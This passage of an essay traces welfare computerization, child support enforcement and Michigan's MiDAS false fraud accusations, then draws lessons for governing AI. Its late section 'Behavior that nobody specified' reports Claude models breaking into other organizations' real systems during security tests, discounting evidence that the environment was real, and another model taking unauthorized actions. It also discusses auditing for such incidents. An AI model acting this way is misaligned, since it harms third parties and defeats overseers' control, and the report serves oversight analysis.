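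National surveys give another reason for caution. Between 1978 and 1991, the program's collections roughly tripled after inflation, but total child support paid nationwide, including private payments, rose only 26 percent, more slowly than the number of mothers who might be owed support. The Green Book suggests that the program may have largely taken over payments that parents would have made anyway. Its figures stop too early to capture the full effects of the 1988 law, so they are better evidence about the first decade of computerization than about the mature systems.

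Even perfect collection would have had a limited effect on poverty. In 1991, 1.26 million poor parents were due child support. If they had received all of it and no welfare, only 140,000 would have escaped poverty. Many of the fathers didn't earn enough.

### Why AFDC could be abolished

Aidinoff thinks computerization left AFDC exposed by making the system opaque and national. Opacity could plausibly weaken a program, since voters are unlikely to defend something they can't see. A national program is also easier to target with a single reform than a collection of local programs is.

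Child support enforcement weakens this explanation because it was just as computerized and national, yet it grew. The 1998 edition of *Child Support Enforcement Program*, the Green Book chapter, says that the law that abolished AFDC made about 50 changes to child support. One created an automated network that linked all the states to information about parents' locations and assets. A week before signing the law, Clinton told an audience in Denver that the government would find parents who refused to pay: "We'll track you down with computers."

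Child support served millions of families outside the welfare system and made money for most state governments, while AFDC served only poor families and voters had resented it for decades. These differences explain better than opacity does why Congress abolished AFDC and expanded child support. Congress had also had the power to rewrite AFDC since 1935, because federal law had always authorized the program.

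The path from 1988 to 1996 was not inevitable either. Clinton vetoed two welfare bills before signing the third, in an election year. Moynihan, who had led the earlier reform, called the new law "the most brutal act of social policy since Reconstruction" in a letter to Clinton quoted by The Militant (2016), a socialist newspaper. He evidently did not think it followed from his own reform. Aidinoff can reply that people often build things that others use for purposes the builders hate, and he has a point here. By 1996, liberals had spent years describing aid as something parents should repay or earn, which made it harder to insist that a mother who did neither was still entitled to it.

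Other programs may have made up part of what families lost. The Nation's *False Promises* follows two Milwaukee mothers, Angie and Jewell, who were slightly better off after leaving welfare for work, mostly because of the earned income tax credit, a federal payment to low-wage workers. They still struggled to pay for electricity and food. Two families cannot establish a national pattern, but the credit goes only to people with earnings, so a mother who could not find or keep a job lost her cash aid and got no credit. Under the rules before 1996, a family that left AFDC because of child support also kept Medicaid for four months, which protected it from sudden medical bills but did not help with rent.

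### Neoliberalism or an older idea of family duty

Aidinoff calls these changes "neoliberalization" in his dissertation but prefers "contract liberalism" in his chapter. The newer term is more useful because it identifies what changed. Tonks praises *Mastery and Drift* for mostly avoiding the word "neoliberalism", which scholars have stretched to cover too much, and for treating liberals as people with their own ideas instead of timid imitators of Reagan.

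Other historians would spread the responsibility more widely. In *Family Values*, Cooper calls Moynihan a neoconservative and treats the period's family politics as a meeting of neoliberalism with a new social conservatism. If Moynihan was a neoconservative, the Family Support Act is weaker evidence of what liberals wanted. In *Remembering Welfare as We Knew It*, Zanoni (2022) points out that historians have found a preoccupation with work and personal responsibility, and racial and gendered control, far back in the history of welfare.

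The child support rules are evidence for these longer histories. The idea that a father should repay whoever supports his child is much older than the New Democrats. Russell Long, who was not one of them, made it national policy in 1975. The liberals of the 1980s improved the records used to enforce this duty and enforced it much more widely.

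## What the history implies for governing AI

Aidinoff has made two arguments that bear on AI. In his welfare research, he argues that governments have used automated systems to deal with citizens for decades, and that failures people blame on the technology often begin in the policy it is used to carry out. The other argument comes from two essays he wrote with David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science at MIT, about how Americans governed nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the lie detector. Welfare is not one of their cases, and a reader could accept either argument while rejecting the other.

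### Sorting people for relief

Aidinoff wrote his relief-checks essay for the Washington Post in March 2021, when Congress was about to send $1,400 to most residents who earned less than $75,000. The version Bunk republished compares those payments with HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website that crashed when people tried to enroll. The site had to confirm each applicant's identity, calculate a subsidy and offer suitable private plans, which meant combining tax data with a credit agency's records. Aidinoff thinks the engineers who repaired it faced a political problem as well as a technical one, because the law required the government to tailor its help to each person. He would judge a relief program by how widely and quickly the money arrives.

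Suppose 40 families in a group of 100 need a $1,400 payment. Paying all 100 costs $140,000. A targeted program that finds only 30 of the 40 costs $42,000, so it saves $98,000 but leaves ten families in need without the payment. Better software might find 36 of the 40, but the agency would still have to decide whether the savings justify missing some families. It should decide that before buying AI to sort applicants.

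HealthCare.gov is an awkward example for Aidinoff because the engineers eventually got it working while the law's individualized design stayed in place. Bad engineering must therefore have caused a good part of the failure. The relief checks also had an income limit, so the government still needed to know what people earned.

### Nuclear secrets, recombinant DNA and the polygraph

Aidinoff and Kaiser published a short version of their argument as *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, and a longer one as a chapter in the 2025 National Academy of Sciences volume.

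Nuclear secrecy began with scientists in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Some journals agreed to hold papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that fission could make a weapon. After the war, Congress made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Officials then used the secrecy rules against their critics, including scientists who had lobbied for civilian control, and the Soviet Union still built a bomb within a few years.

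In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create dangerous bacteria and called for a voluntary pause. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to draft safety rules, which became the basis of federal guidelines in 1976. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves, and Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*, instead emphasize the public oversight that followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor held a public hearing on the evening the guidelines came out, and a local board then met twice a week through the autumn to question Harvard and MIT researchers. The board called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The city could have banned the work, but in February 1977 it adopted an ordinance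 regulating it instead.

No body like the Cambridge board reviewed the polygraph. John Larson, a police officer studying physiology, used his version in a theft case in 1921, and newspapers named it the "lie detector". Courts soon refused to accept its results as evidence, but by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants and staff. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same path, with police departments buying commercial systems that no regulator has checked.

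The history suggests that AI researchers' efforts to police themselves are not enough, that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that reviews must be repeated as the technology and its uses change.

The cases support the point about self-policing well. The call for outside oversight needs a qualification, since the FBI and Congress watched the nuclear program closely, and Aidinoff and Kaiser treat the result as a warning. Much depends on whether the public can see what the overseers are doing. Recurring reviews have had some effect, since scientific panels doubted the polygraph in both 1983 and 2003, which helped keep it out of courtrooms. The essay describes its "unchecked propagation" elsewhere, but that overlooks a 1988 law in which Congress banned most private employers from using it. Repeated expert criticism probably helped, but the employers had to be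 stopped by law.

Cambridge's example may also be hard to copy. Its residents had a mayor on their side and could threaten to shut the research down. Families applying for welfare in Mississippi had far less power over the companies that wrote MAVERICS. A better model for them might be the review boards that have overseen federally funded research on human subjects since the 1970s. These boards are permanent, and each must have at least one member who represents nonscientific concerns.

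### The Blueprint and *Auditing AI*

The White House science office released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, while Aidinoff was the office's chief of staff. A large staff worked on the document after a long public consultation, so its overlap with his welfare research does not show that he supplied the ideas.

The Blueprint lists five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The last two matter most to someone claiming benefits. With notice, the mother whose reported earnings from cleaning did not match an old record would learn that a computer had found the mismatch and which record it had used. With a human alternative, she could show someone with the power to correct the file that her employer had since cut her hours. The Blueprint's examples of harm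 include people who lost wages and tax refunds, without any review by a person, after an unemployment system wrongly flagged them for fraud.

She could not have enforced any of this, because the Blueprint was nonbinding, but some of its ideas did become federal requirements. Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in March 2024 his budget office told agencies to test AI systems that affect people's rights and to give people ways to contest the systems' decisions. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His budget office replaced the memo in April 2025 but still required testing, human oversight and appeals for what it called high-impact AI. Both memos applied to federal agencies, but states run most of the systems in Aidinoff's history.

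*Auditing AI* (2026) has eleven authors, so it is weak evidence of Aidinoff's own views, but it adds a practical method to the other work. The Blueprint calls for safe and effective systems, and an audit is a way to find out whether a particular system is. For example, auditors of a benefits program could submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, or ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of past cases again without seeing the computer's answers.

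### Michigan's false fraud findings

Even a very small audit would have exposed the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state used to handle unemployment insurance claims and accuse unemployed people of fraud. Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build a system that would check eligibility and catch fraud.

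*Automated Stategraft*, by Kohl, reports that MiDAS issued more than 60,000 findings of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, and that 93 percent of them were wrong. The system falsely accused about 40,000 people, some more than once. A proper check of ten randomly chosen findings would have found about nine errors on average. But the agency had laid off many of its staff, and the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

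State law made each error expensive for the person accused. Someone who had received $10,000 in benefits had to repay it with a 400 percent penalty, a total of $50,000 plus interest. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

Grant Bauserman, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, before the matter was resolved. That September it reviewed the information he had sent and found he had been eligible all along. It later returned his money. Another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, missed his chance to appeal because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer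 used.

Claimants paid first and had to prove the mistake afterward. Carr reports that people lost homes and cars, went bankrupt, and still failed credit checks years later.

Publicity appears to have stopped the automatic findings. Kohl quotes the company that built MiDAS, which maintained that the system had worked as the state intended. According to the company, newspaper coverage then led officials to suggest, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now." Bauserman filed his lawsuit in September 2015, after the automatic findings had ended, so his case was mainly about compensation. The legislature later cut the penalty from 400 to 100 percent.

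Compensation took much longer. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), the state supreme court ruled in 2019 that only people who had first lost money on or after March 9, 2015 could join the case. In 2022 the court ruled 4 to 3 that the claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. It ruled before any trial and assumed their allegations were true. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The state had repaid others separately. But Kohl writes that the state was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, even if they had never received the accusation.

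The Michigan case largely supports Aidinoff's view that technical failures begin in policy. Policymakers set the penalty and the appeal deadline, and officials chose to let the software issue fraud accusations without review. Still, a program that identified fraud correctly would have done far less damage under the same harsh law. Bad programming produced most of the errors, which policy then turned into debts of tens of thousands of dollars.

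The case also has much in common with the older welfare systems. The agency treated a benefit as a debt and collected it from tax refunds, much as states had done with child support. Kohl adds that MiDAS became the basis for commercial software that other states could buy, another example of technological federalism. Michigan hired Deloitte, the firm that is replacing Mississippi's old systems, to build MiDAS's successor. The new system opened on November 9, 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that the state wants it to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on unusual claims.

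### Who pays for a mistake

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev 2026) compares MiDAS with five other state and county systems. It scores each system at two or three moments in its history on six features, including the quality of appeals and the place of human judgment. Dedyaev considers the most important feature to be who bears the burden when the system wrongly flags someone.

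Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people likely to become homeless, so that staff can offer them help. If the model flags the wrong person, the county pays for help they may not have needed. In Michigan, a wrong flag could cost a claimant a tax refund. Dedyaev finds that the Los Angeles program did not become more punitive over four years, although California was under great pressure over its spending on homelessness.

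This is a useful way to examine a system before anyone buys it, but the comparison favors Los Angeles because a program that only offers help has no one to punish. Such a program can still make a serious mistake by overlooking someone who then loses their home. Fraud detection inevitably involves accusing people, but a state can keep paying them and leave their tax refunds alone until a person has heard their side.

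Dedyaev also argues that systems drift easily toward control and that moving them back takes great outside force. The dates don't support his claim that switching MiDAS off required nine years of litigation, since the automatic findings stopped in less than two years and most of the later effort went into getting people compensated. At one point he also describes MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, which began more than six years after its launch. Given these errors, and because he did all the scoring himself, the six cases are better as illustrations than as proof of a general law.

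Two cases should worry anyone who expects audits to be enough. New York's labor department said it had prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud. When the state comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data for an independent assessment, which they had no power to compel. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use a risk score when screening reports of child abuse and neglect. Nine years of outside evaluations, press investigation and federal scrutiny did not change any of the features that Dedyaev measured. Some of that stability was good, because staff continued to exercise real judgment and often overrode the score, but families still had no way to appeal it.

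### Behavior that nobody specified

All of this assumes that a system does roughly what somebody told it to do. If MAVERICS wrongly stopped a family's benefits, a programmer could in principle find the rule or record that caused it. Current AI models can take actions that no one wrote down or wanted, which is the most serious reason to doubt that the history of welfare software is much help in governing them.

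Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its own operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions, which a misconfiguration cannot explain because the testers had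 deliberately given it internet access.

Incidents like these are much harder to find than the errors of Michigan's MiDAS, which ten random checks would have exposed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other incidents as serious. Even thousands of random checks across those transcripts would almost certainly have missed all four break-ins. Anyone auditing such a model needs tests designed to provoke rare behavior, and probably the help of other AI systems to read the results.

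Aidinoff and Kaiser would presumably reply that people and institutions still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic and its partners chose to run the models without their usual safeguards for these tests, and someone set up the faulty environment. This is a good answer to who should be held responsible. Just as Michigan could not escape its obligations by pointing to MiDAS, a company should not be able to escape its own because its model did something unexpected. But holding a company responsible doesn't enable it to predict what its model will do, and compensation is a poor remedy for harm on a very large scale. The welfare history offers little help with the technical problem of predicting a model's behavior.

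The history is more helpful on whether companies should be left to investigate themselves. Anthropic published these incidents and arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review them, but under a purely voluntary arrangement another company could keep quiet. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of its kind. The law puts two of Aidinoff and Kaiser's lessons into practice, since the auditors come from outside the company and the audits are repeated. It is less clear whether the law also brings in people beyond the experts, because professional auditors are experts too. Annual audits may also be too infrequent for models that change every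 few months.

The Illinois law covers the companies that develop these models, so it would not have stopped Michigan from using MiDAS. Benefits agencies need separate rules. Kohl reports that the US Department of Labor now bars states from letting such systems decide unemployment cases without human review. That rule would have addressed Michigan's most obvious failure, provided the reviewers had enough time and authority to disagree with the computer. But in a 2022 survey cited by Dedyaev, the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and found that the oversight often gave people no meaningful control.
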